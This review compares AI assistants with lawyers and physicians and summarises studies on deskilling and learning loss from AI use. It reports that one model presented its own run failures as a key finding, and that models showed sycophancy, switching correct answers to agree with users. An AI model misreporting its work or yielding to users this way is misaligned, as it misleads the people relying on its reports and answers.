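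*VLAIR* (2025), a test by Vals, a company that evaluates AI products, gave its human experts much better conditions. Lawyers at a US firm had two weeks to answer 200 legal research questions, using any resource except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing whether a lawyer or an AI product had written them. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40% and presentation for 10%. Four AI products, including ChatGPT, scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%.

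The lawyers did better on four of the ten types of question, mainly those that required context, judgement or the law of several jurisdictions. They also had fewer scores of zero. Their answers were often right but incomplete, and a client may prefer that to a fuller answer with a greater chance of being worthless. Vals let companies withdraw their products before publication, and at least one of the remaining companies is a Vals customer, so the published scores may overstate the AI products' performance, which matters because their overall lead is modest.

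### Answering a question and doing a job

All of these tests supplied the question and the relevant facts, but much of a specialist's work is establishing what those are. A patient may ask which painkiller to take for a headache without mentioning that their vision has become blurred, and a good physician will ask about such symptoms. Chat assistants can ask follow-up questions too, but these tests don't measure whether they ask the right ones.

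Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI progress, tested six recent models on its own employees' work, and staff graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports that no model met the standard for an employee on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of that standard on average, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did 17 points better, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

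*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), an account of the previous round, explains why a score of 65% still counts as failure. In one experiment, an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, set a limit on text length so low that 22% of the runs could not produce an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the systems it was testing. A manager who received that report would have to find the mistake and redo the work. Models did better on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis. The institute dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt.

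Epoch is a single employer and judged the models by its own standards, but its results are compatible with those from law and medicine. An AI can answer a question about contracts better than a professor without being able to take over the professor's job. Someone who has a clear question loses less by skipping the specialist than someone who only knows that something is wrong.

### How an AI's answer goes out of date

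A model learns from text collected up to a certain date, called the *training cutoff*. For years, many physicians advised older people without heart disease to take a daily low-dose aspirin to prevent a first heart attack. In April 2022, the US Preventive Services Task Force advised people aged 60 or over not to start. A model with a cutoff in March 2022 could not have learned this.

A later cutoff only partly solves the problem. Training text up to June 2022 would include the new advice, but also decades of articles, leaflets and forum posts recommending aspirin. Models pick up what is common in that text, so they can repeat the old advice because people wrote about it more often.

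*Retrieval* means fetching documents at the time of the question and giving them to the model, so that it can use and cite them. It can make an answer more current, but each step can go wrong:

1. The assistant either runs a search or answers directly. If it answers directly, the training cutoff still applies.
2. It turns the question into search terms and ranks the results. A superseded guideline may rank above its replacement because its wording is closer to the question or because more websites link to it.
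3. It reads some of the text it has found. If it reads only a short extract and never opens the document, it can miss the date or a notice that the guideline has been withdrawn.
4. It writes an answer with links. The answer may combine a new document with old information from training, and a reader who never opens the links won't notice.

As the dermatology experiment with CORA showed, even physicians who look at the citations can be misled by them.

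Chanda and colleagues also tested retrieval on recent material, using 998 questions they wrote from dermatology case reports from 2025 or later, after the training cutoff of every model they tested. The retrieval system, CORA, checks whether it has found enough to answer the question and searches again if it hasn't. With CORA, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 77.1% to 80.5%, and that of Gemma 3, a much weaker model, rose from 37.5% to 60.2%. Retrieval can evidently make up for much missing knowledge, but Gemma 3 with retrieval was still far less accurate than GPT-5 without it.

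These figures cover only the 437 questions for which the system found enough material within three rounds of searching. It did not find enough for the other 561, so the gains would probably be smaller in ordinary use. A new case also does not necessarily require new knowledge. A report from 2025 may describe a disease that dermatologists have recognised for a century, and a model can diagnose it from old textbooks. The same is true of the published hospital cases on which Brodeur and colleagues tested an early version of o1. The model included the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of the cases from before its cutoff and 73.5% of those from after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Such tests are good at ruling out memorised answers, but testing whether a model is current would require questions whose right answers have changed.

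Retrieval helps most when the model's own knowledge is limited or out of date. In the test with law professors, NotebookLM could search the course textbook, but the judges preferred Gemini without the textbook in about 60% of direct comparisons. Introductory contract law changes slowly, and Gemini had apparently learned enough of it in training. The sources an assistant can search also matter. Vals found that specialised legal products generally cited better sources than ChatGPT, except on questions that required the latest information. ChatGPT searched the open web, while legal products often search only their own databases, which have more reliable sources but can lack recent developments.

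### How specialists fall behind

Specialists have no training cutoff, but new findings can take many years to reach their patients. In *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011) reviewed studies of the delay between medical research and practice. Several found an average delay of about 17 years. Morris and colleagues warn that the studies used different start and end points to measure the delay, so the number is not a reliable estimate of how long a typical physician takes to adopt a new treatment.

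*Cumulative Meta-Analysis of Therapeutic Trials for Myocardial Infarction* (Lau, Antman and colleagues, 1992) combined the results of trials of heart attack treatments in the order in which they had appeared. By 1973, the combined results already showed that streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, saved lives. Most textbooks and expert reviews did not recommend routine treatment with such drugs until more than ten years later. The evidence was less clear in 1973 than it is in hindsight, because researchers had not yet combined the trials in this way.

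Experienced physicians can still fall behind current practice, and their experience may even contribute to it. *The Relationship between Clinical Experience and Quality of Health Care* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) reviewed 62 evaluations of physicians' knowledge and care. In 32 of them, physicians who had been in practice longer did worse on every outcome measured, and only two found any improvement with experience. Many of these evaluations checked whether physicians knew or followed current guidelines, so they would not have measured an older physician's skill with an unusual patient.

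An AI can find and read a new guideline on the day it appears, which no busy physician can do across a whole field. But it learned medicine from textbooks and reviews that specialists wrote, including those that were ten years behind. Specialists have an advantage in the narrow area where they do research, because they hear about results at conferences before publication and know which trials their colleagues distrust. Some of their slowness is justified, since many promising early findings turn out to be wrong. A fair test would ask both specialists and AI about recently changed advice, which none of these studies did.

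### One-sided answers

A balanced answer gives each view space according to the evidence for it. *Fifteen-Year Outcomes after Monitoring, Surgery, or Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer* (Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues, 2023) followed 1,643 men whose cancer had been found early. About 97% did not die of the disease, whether they started with monitoring, surgery or radiotherapy. A balanced answer to a man in that position would present all three as reasonable and explain how their side effects differ, but it would not need to include a herbal cure.

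AI search tools often present only one side of a debate. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2025) examined AI search engines and "deep research" agents, which read many web pages before writing a report. On debated questions, the tools frequently gave one-sided and highly confident answers. The deep research agents were less overconfident but still one-sided. Across the systems, only 40% to 80% of citations supported the statements they accompanied. Reading more pages evidently does not make an answer balanced if the tool selects pages that agree with the user's phrasing.

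Assistants also tend to agree with the user, which researchers call *sycophancy*. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) asked three models mathematical and medical questions and then disputed their answers. The models changed their answers in about 58% of cases, usually from wrong to right, but in about 15% of all cases from right to wrong. These models are now old, but the problem could persist because companies train assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one.

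Physicians give in to patients too. Kravitz, Epstein and colleagues (2005), in *Influence of Patients' Requests for Direct-to-Consumer Advertised Antidepressants*, sent actors to 152 physicians. Some of the actors described distress after a stressful event, for which there is little evidence that antidepressants help. Physicians prescribed these actors an antidepressant in 55% of visits when they asked for a brand they had seen advertised, and in 10% when they made no request. Nobody has shown whether a chat assistant would be better or worse at resisting the same request.

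A summary can become unbalanced by leaving out a study's limits. If a drug helped 200 middle-aged men in one trial, "the drug helped these patients" is a fair summary, but "the drug is effective" is an overgeneralisation. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Three of the models, including ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. In one of the few direct comparisons of balance between AI and human experts, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in the experts' summaries of the same medical studies. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies made them overgeneralise more.

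AI may also draw on a narrow range of sources. *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues, 2025) found that models asked to suggest references for scientific papers favoured highly cited work even more than the papers themselves did. An answer with this bias could easily leave out a well-supported minority position that few people cite.

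### Specialists' own biases

Specialists tend to recommend the treatment they provide. In 2000, before the prostate cancer trial reported its results, Fowler, McNaughton Collins and colleagues surveyed American specialists for *Comparison of Recommendations by Urologists and Radiation Oncologists for Treatment of Clinically Localized Prostate Cancer*. For men with early cancer who were expected to live at least ten more years, 93% of urologists, who perform the surgery, preferred surgery. Most radiation oncologists thought radiotherapy was just as good. These preferences need not come from money, since surgeons see their own successes, and people who doubt the value of an operation are less likely to spend their careers performing it.

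Companies can influence specialists as well. In *Pharmaceutical Industry–Sponsored Meals and Physician Prescribing Patterns for Medicare Beneficiaries*, DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues (2016) compared US records of drug-company gifts with prescriptions. Physicians who had accepted even one meal promoting a brand-name drug prescribed it more often than those who had accepted none. The meals may not be the cause, because companies may invite physicians who already like their products.

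A chat assistant learns from research that companies paid for and from articles by specialists with a favourite procedure, so its answers can be slanted even though it earns no fee for surgery. This slant is harder to allow for than a specialist's. A patient can guess which way a surgeon will lean and ask a radiation oncologist for a second opinion. An assistant's answer may lean towards what the user already seems to believe, so two patients with opposite views could each become more certain.

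### Whom to ask first

An AI is a reasonable first resort for a clear question with a settled answer, such as what a contract term means or what might explain a list of symptoms. The best evidence for this comes from tests that compared AI with hurried experts, who are often the kind people can get. An AI is also useful for listing options before a visit to someone who provides only one of them. Users will get a more balanced list if they leave out their own preference and ask for the strongest argument against each option.

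If the answer may have changed recently, it is better to start with the current document from whoever sets the rule, such as a court, a tax authority or a guideline committee. An AI with retrieval can help find it, but the user should open it and check the date. A specialist may be as out of date as a model on questions outside their own narrow field.

A specialist is the better choice when the answer depends on an examination, local circumstances or facts that the person asking doesn't know are relevant, and when someone has to carry the work through from start to finish. The results from Vals suggest that a specialist is also better for legal questions that involve several jurisdictions, although ChatGPT was the only participant that did no worse on those than on simpler ones.

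Studies comparing AI with specialists lag behind the release of new models. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) had 149 US physicians judge answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenEvidence, a medical search assistant, without knowing which tool wrote each answer. It included no answers from physicians, so it can show which tool physicians prefer but not whether any of the tools is better than asking a colleague. The missing experiment on balance would send the same patients' questions to surgeons, radiation oncologists and several AI models, and have a panel compare each reply with the trial evidence.

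## Do experienced professionals lose skills they already have?

Following a wrong answer does harm while the AI is in use, but professionals may also become worse at working without it. Most discussion of this possibility goes back to a single study of colonoscopy, a procedure in which a physician inspects the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The AI in that study was an image detector, not an LLM. It marks possible growths on the live video, but the physician doesn't ask it questions and it gives no explanations.

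### The Polish colonoscopy study

Endoscopists, the physicians who perform colonoscopies, look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Nobody can count the adenomas an endoscopist misses, so clinics track the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one. Henry and East (2026) explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* that this rate correlates with how many patients later develop bowel cancer despite the examination, and how many die of it. They think this is probably because the rate reflects how carefully and completely the endoscopist inspects the bowel.

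*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. The centres introduced the AI detector in late 2021 as part of a trial, after which it switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the detector was introduced with those from AI-free days in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction to give the endoscopists time to get used to the tool.

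| | Examinations | Examinations that found an adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The endoscopists' unaided adenoma detection rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). They found adenomas in 145 of the 648 later patients. If the two groups of patients were alike, the same endoscopists would have found adenomas in about 184 of them at the earlier rate, so they missed adenomas in about 39 people that they would previously have found.

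The study found no decline in detection of the most dangerous growths. Endoscopists found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per examination in both periods, and cancer in six patients before AI was introduced and eight afterwards. But such growths are rare, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

### What else changed that winter

The results of a before-and-after comparison reflect everything that changed between the two periods. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme for most of the year, and the four centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London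 suggests that the heavier workload could have lowered detection by leaving doctors tired or short of time. Records of how long each endoscopist spent inspecting the bowel would help to test this, but the researchers didn't have them.

The mix of patients also changed. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, which should lower the detection rate, while the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which should raise it. After adjustment for these differences, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after the AI was introduced. But the adjustment for age only separated patients under 60 from older ones, and 37% of patients had no clear reason for the examination in their records. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks unmeasured differences likely remain. Zhou also notes that the paper doesn't make clear whether all the later patients without AI were randomly assigned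 to that group. Even perfect randomisation would only make them comparable to the patients examined with AI that winter, not to those examined in the autumn.

Lost skill alone also doesn't easily explain the results of the examinations done with AI. Their detection rate was 25.3%, lower than the endoscopists had achieved without AI a few months earlier, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of randomised trials in which AI raised detection by about eight percentage points. They suggest those trials may have exaggerated the benefit, because exposure to AI could have worsened the unaided examinations used for comparison. But the figures would look the same if a heavier workload or a different mix of patients had lowered detection on all days that winter and AI had made up for part of the drop.

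The fall was also uneven. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the fourteen men. The women performed about a quarter of the later unaided examinations but account for roughly two-thirds of the shortfall. Detection fell at all four centres, but by more at the two with the highest initial rates. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Rajiv Bhuta, a gastroenterologist at Temple University, told GI & Hepatology News that an individual physician's rate might vary by 8% or more by chance in such a small dataset. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the overall fall, which combines the results of all 19 endoscopists.

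### Less ability or less effort?

Even if the AI did cause the fall, the endoscopists may have been as capable as before and simply looked less carefully. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the endoscopists may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards a similar explanation, proposing that people who get used to AI support become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they have to decide without it.

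Eye-tracking offers some support. In an experiment by Troya and colleagues, endoscopists moved their eyes over a shorter distance when the AI was on. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, in a letter about the Polish study, take this to mean that users wait for the AI's markings instead of searching systematically. The experiment doesn't show whether this effect lasts once the AI is off.

In another letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call a third possibility "skill reallocation". Endoscopists with a reliable detector might spend less effort scanning each image and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills that staff need when the AI is unavailable or misleading.

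A missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient whether the endoscopist was inattentive or has lost the skill to recognise it, but the remedies differ. An endoscopist who has stopped paying attention may only need a reminder, while one who can no longer recognise a flat adenoma needs training. Inattention should also be quicker to reverse than a lost ability, because people can start making an effort again as soon as they know they will be working without AI.

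In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call their work hypothesis-generating and say the field needs better trials to test whether the effect is real. They also agree with Levartovsky and Kopylov that the fall might have been larger if they had counted sessile serrated lesions, another kind of growth that can lead to cancer and takes more effort to detect.

### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

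A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no loss of skill after endoscopists stopped using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. The endoscopists worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again, and the trial measured how often they found a polyp at least five millimetres across. For the six who had already performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies, the rate was 28.3% before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

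Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days during the period when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian ones had stopped using it. Any decline might therefore disappear once endoscopists stop using AI, which would fit a drop in effort better than a loss of ability.

The Norwegian result is also weaker evidence against deskilling than it first appears. The AI did not help the experienced endoscopists find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it, in which case it was unlikely to erode their skills. The measure left out smaller polyps, which may be the easiest to overlook. The statistical uncertainty is also large enough that the experienced group's true rate could have fallen to about 23%, nearly as big a drop as in Poland.

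A much longer study in Japan also found no decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a centre where half the examination rooms had AI. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 endoscopists took part. Those who started with high detection rates continued to improve in the rooms without AI, and the others showed no significant change. Three years is long enough for a lasting loss of skill to develop, but endoscopists could also improve for other reasons in that time, which could hide the loss.

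Henry and East draw a less reassuring conclusion from the Japanese data, that AI may have distracted endoscopists with trivial growths. The endoscopists found invasive cancer in 1.8% of the patients they examined without AI but only 0.7% of those they examined with it. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers answer that these percentages represent only 31 and 16 cancers, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in ways the study did not measure. The objection concerns how well people work with AI and does not address whether they lose skill without it.

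Together, these studies make it plausible that experienced endoscopists look less carefully on the occasional day without AI, but they do not show that anyone lost the ability to find adenomas.

### Accountants who forgot routine work

An older case provides better evidence of lost ability. A 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues looked at accountants who had spent more than ten years using an automated accounting system, which was conventional software rather than AI. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reports that by the time the accountants no longer had the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

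The accountants had used their tool for longer than the Polish endoscopists had, and it had done more of the work. The endoscopists still performed every examination themselves, often without AI, and the researchers followed them for only a few months. The accountants had apparently gone years without doing some tasks at all.

A loss like this is easy to miss while the software is running, because the accounts keep coming out right and nobody has a reason to try the work by hand. The case can't show how common such losses are, since it involved one group of workers and came to light only because they lost the tool.

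Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026), in *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, argue that deskilling is a legitimate concern only when a machine performs a whole medical task, and that current AI merely assists. They compare AI to the calculator, which they say freed mathematicians for harder problems. The accountants' case fits this argument, because the software had taken over whole tasks. The Polish result would contradict the argument if further trials confirm it, because the detector only assisted. Oettl and colleagues offer no new data, and much of the research they cite measures how well physicians perform with AI, whereas the dispute is about how well they perform without it.

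### Surveys of feared skill loss

Scientific American reported in June 2026 that 77% of US physicians and 70% of nurses surveyed were worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. The figures come from Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026), based on an Ipsos poll of 203 doctors and 152 nurses in March. Wolters Kluwer sells reference works to clinicians, so it has a commercial interest in their doubts about general-purpose AI. The survey also found that 68% of patients were concerned about clinicians losing skills, though patients are unlikely to have experienced such a loss themselves.

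Surveys differ widely on how many clinicians worry about losing skills. The American Medical Association surveyed physicians in 2026, as AuntMinnie's *Physicians mixed on patient use of AI to interpret radiology results* reports. According to eMarketer's *81% of doctors report AI use, but ‘deskilling’ is a top concern*, 88% expressed at least mild apprehension about skill loss, and 70% were very or somewhat concerned about the skills of today's students and residents. In another survey of clinicians, described by Diagnostic Imaging, only 39% expressed concern about over-reliance and a resulting loss of skills. Differences in wording could explain much of this gap, since the 88% includes physicians who were only mildly apprehensive.

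None of these surveys tested anyone's skill. A physician who always works with AI has little chance to notice a decline in unaided performance, and one who has read about the Polish study may worry without having lost any skill. The figures are good evidence that professionals would take the problem seriously, but not that it exists.

### The missing studies of LLM users

No published study appears to have followed experienced programmers, physicians or lawyers through months of using an LLM and then tested them without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review whose author searched four databases in the summer of 2026, included studies of physicians' unaided performance after exposure to AI, but the only one it appraises is the Polish colonoscopy study. Experiments with LLMs have mostly measured people's work while they have access to the AI, or what they learn from an unfamiliar task.

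The colonoscopy results are a poor guide to what a study of LLM users would find. An AI detector helps with one narrow visual task, and the endoscopist still has to examine the whole bowel. An LLM can draft the entire diagnosis, program or legal argument, so its users could lose much more practice. But they choose when to consult it, and a lawyer who uses it for half of the week's questions still gets practice on the other half.

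A randomised trial could provide the missing evidence. Suppose 300 experienced lawyers who regularly review contracts and research case law take tests of both skills without AI. For the next year, half may use an LLM for contracts but not for research, and the other half may use it for research but not for contracts. At the end, everyone takes new tests without AI, and the graders don't know who used it for what. Each skill would have a comparison group, and recruiting would be easier than for a trial in which some people have to give up AI altogether.

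To separate ability from effort, the researchers could offer a random half of the lawyers a generous bonus for accuracy on the final tests. Suppose the lawyers who review contracts with AI and those who review them unaided both find 80 of 100 faulty clauses at the start. A year later, without a bonus, the AI group finds 72 and the unaided group finds 79, so the estimated loss from using AI is seven clauses. If lawyers in the AI group find 78 when offered the bonus, and the bonus makes no difference to the unaided group, most of that loss was a lack of effort. If they still find only 72, they have probably lost some of the skill. Another test after a month of unaided work would show how quickly they recover.

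The trial would have to track whether participants secretly used AI for work they were supposed to do without it, since that would make the groups more alike and hide a loss of skill. The trial might also underestimate the loss if practice in legal research helps lawyers maintain their skill with contracts. Faster models released during the year would change how much work the lawyers delegated, but the final tests would remain meaningful because the lawyers would take them without AI.

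## Do people learn less when an AI supplies the answer?

It is easier to study whether beginners fail to learn a skill than whether experts lose one. An experimenter can choose a skill that none of the participants have, give a random half of them an AI, and test everyone without the AI an hour later.

### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. The participants had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with it, such as a timer that prints every second while other functions run. Half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write the whole solution if asked. The researchers told everyone to work as fast as possible and to expect a quiz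 afterward. Nobody could use AI in the quiz.

The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The paper reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance. The assistant saved about two minutes on average, which could easily be chance, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. It did help people finish. Everyone who had it completed both programs, while four of the 26 programmers without it ran out of time on the second.

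The gap was widest on questions about debugging, which means finding and explaining errors in code. Programmers without the assistant ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone, so they got more practice at debugging. Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare types of question, so the debugging result is more tentative than the overall one.

More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic calls them "mostly junior". Participants without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience. The experiment is therefore about learning something new, which experienced programmers also have to do whenever a project adopts an unfamiliar tool.

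Shen and Tamkin's study also shows how hard it is to keep a comparison group from using AI. In the first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter instructions. They then recruited from a different platform and checked screen recordings.

### Six ways of using the assistant

The recordings also revealed how people had used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin sorted 24 of the 26 people who had it into six patterns:

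| Pattern | What people did | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI delegation | Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Progressive AI reliance | Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Iterative AI debugging | Repeatedly had the AI fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 |
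| Hybrid code-explanation | Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Generation-then-comprehension | Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

People who asked the AI only about concepts scored about as well as the average programmer without AI, and took no longer. Using AI this way might avoid the loss in learning, but this result may not be enough to recommend it.

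But people chose their own pattern. A programmer who already half understands a library can ask a good conceptual question, while one who is lost may have little choice but to paste in error messages. The quiz scores would then partly reflect what people knew before they used the assistant. This would easily explain the low score for iterative debugging in particular, since people who struggle need more repairs. The groups are also tiny. The 86% is an average of two people, and replacing one of them could change it a great deal. Shen and Tamkin therefore don't claim that the patterns caused the scores.

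The whole field lacks a direct test of whether people learn less when they do less of the thinking themselves. In the experiments that Fan reviewed, researchers randomly assigned access to an AI, or the kind of help it gave, but never how much of the thinking people did. Trials that compare different designs of assistant come closest to such a test.

### Fractions and reading after the AI is gone

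In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested simpler skills on many more people. Their three experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension, had 1,222 US participants, recruited online. One of the harder fraction problems was of the form (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. About half the participants, chosen at random, had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with each problem and its solution, so they could get the solution just by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and all participants were given three final problems to do alone. They could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

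| Experiment | People analysed (AI, no AI) | Final problems solved (AI, no AI) | Final problems skipped (AI, no AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 185, 120 | 57%, 74% | 20%, 11% |
| 2. Fractions, improved design | 308, 277 | 71%, 77% | 10%, 7% |
| 3. Reading | 85, 83 | 76%, 89% | 8%, 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. To remove people who could not do basic fractions, Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. People with the AI could reach three by copying its answers. The rule excluded 26% of the group without AI but only 3% of the group with it, so more of the weakest participants remained in the AI group.

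The second experiment fixed this by having everyone attempt three easy problems without help at the start. Liu and colleagues excluded people who got all three wrong or failed an attention check, and the exclusion rates were similar (12% with AI and 13% without). They also gave the comparison group a sidebar of solutions its members had already seen, and removed it at the same point as the AI. The shortfall shrank from 17 percentage points to six (71% against 77%). This effect is small but still statistically significant, and it is the better estimate for fractions. The difference in skipping was no longer significant.

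At the end of the second experiment, 61% of the people given the AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while the 27% who had mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. The remaining 12% said they had not used the AI, and they solved 89%. The comparison group hadn't used AI either and solved only 77%, so the 37 people who had the AI but didn't use it were probably better at fractions, or more determined, to begin with. The same could be true of those who asked for hints. The groups did not differ significantly on the opening problems, but three easy fraction problems are a crude measure of ability.

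### How much of the drop is lost motivation?

Part of the shortfall came from people giving up. Skipped problems count as unsolved, and in each experiment the gap in skipping was about half the gap in solving (nine points out of 17, three out of six, and seven out of 13). If people would have solved every extra problem they skipped, giving up would account for about half of the shortfall. The true share could be smaller, because people tend to skip problems they can't do, or larger, because someone who has lost interest can type a careless answer instead of skipping.

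Giving up probably isn't the whole explanation. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI solved about 79% of the problems they attempted, compared with 83% in the other group.

Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem ought to take, so working alone feels harder than before. The setting probably made this worse. The participants were online workers paid a flat fee, nothing depended on their answers, and they had just lost a tool that made a dull task easy. A nurse calculating a dose has better reasons to persist. Offering a bonus for accuracy, as proposed above for lawyers, would show how much of the drop is due to lack of effort.

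Any remaining gap doesn't necessarily mean that the AI damaged an ability. The comparison group had just worked through 11 problems alone and seen the right solution after each mistake, while many people in the AI group had hardly practised. No group spent those minutes on something unrelated, so the experiment can't separate harm done by the AI from the effect of missed practice. Missing that practice is still a problem for someone trying to learn fractions.

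### Tests days and weeks later

Liu and colleagues tested people right after removing the AI, and Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz right after the programming, so neither test can show whether a difference lasts.

In one experiment, people who used AI learned less, and the gap was still there two days later. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026) analysed 55 computing students who solved three problems in the programming language C with either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. The ChatGPT users' code scored 89% and the others' 69%. But when the students answered questions about the tasks from memory, the ChatGPT users scored 41% and the others 53%. Two days later, the scores were 39% and 52%. The ChatGPT users had taken in less to begin with, but they did not forget noticeably faster.

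A larger drop between two tests does not necessarily mean that people learned less. *Short-Term Gains, Long-Term Gaps* (2025) compared ChatGPT, Google, an electronic textbook and a control group, and found that the ChatGPT group's scores fell notably between the first test and a later one. They fell further than the control group's because they started higher, and on the first task the ChatGPT group still averaged 65.5 on the later test, compared with 59.3 for the control group.

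*ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (2025), a trial by Barcaui, had the longest gap between learning and testing, about 45 days. 120 business students at a Brazilian university each had two weeks to prepare a ten-minute presentation on a topic in AI. Half could use ChatGPT, and Barcaui told the rest not to use any AI. In a surprise test after the gap, the ChatGPT group scored 57.5% and the others 68.5%.

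The ChatGPT group had also spent less time preparing, an average of 3.2 hours compared with 5.8. When Barcaui adjusted for study time, the gap narrowed from 11 percentage points to 6.5. Much of the loss may therefore come from studying less rather than from learning less per hour. Students who notice they are studying less can spend some of the saved time studying.

Other features of the trial make the result hard to interpret. Each student prepared a single topic, but the test covered every topic, so most questions were about material that a student had not prepared but might have learned from classmates' talks or elsewhere. Only 85 of the 120 students took the test. Nobody checked whether the comparison group avoided AI, and the pilot studies with programmers suggest that some students in that group may not have, which would make the true gap larger. Barcaui also describes the ChatGPT users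 as forgetting faster, but the trial had no test at the start, and the forgetting curves are based on the assumption that both groups began at 100%.

### Maths homework before and after ChatGPT

Experiments with a few hundred people can't show whether students in general are learning less. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of this in 3.2 million interactions from 2015 to 2025 on ALEKS, a commercial math-learning platform. It compares word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require manipulating a plot on the screen. If students were getting answers from AI, the time they spent on word problems should have fallen relative to graph problems after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

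By the third quarter of 2025, the time students spent on word problems had fallen by 27% in college, 31% in high school and 9% in middle school. There was no detectable change among ten- and eleven-year-olds, who have less freedom to use a chatbot. In a related placement test for college students, response times showed the same pattern only when nobody was supervising. These findings are good evidence that many older students were using AI to finish word problems faster.

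The evidence that students learned less is weaker. In supervised placement tests, their odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If 70% of students would have got a problem right, a drop of this size would lower that to about 64%. The estimate comes from 6,698 responses, and the true drop in the odds could be anywhere from 2% to 44%. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%.

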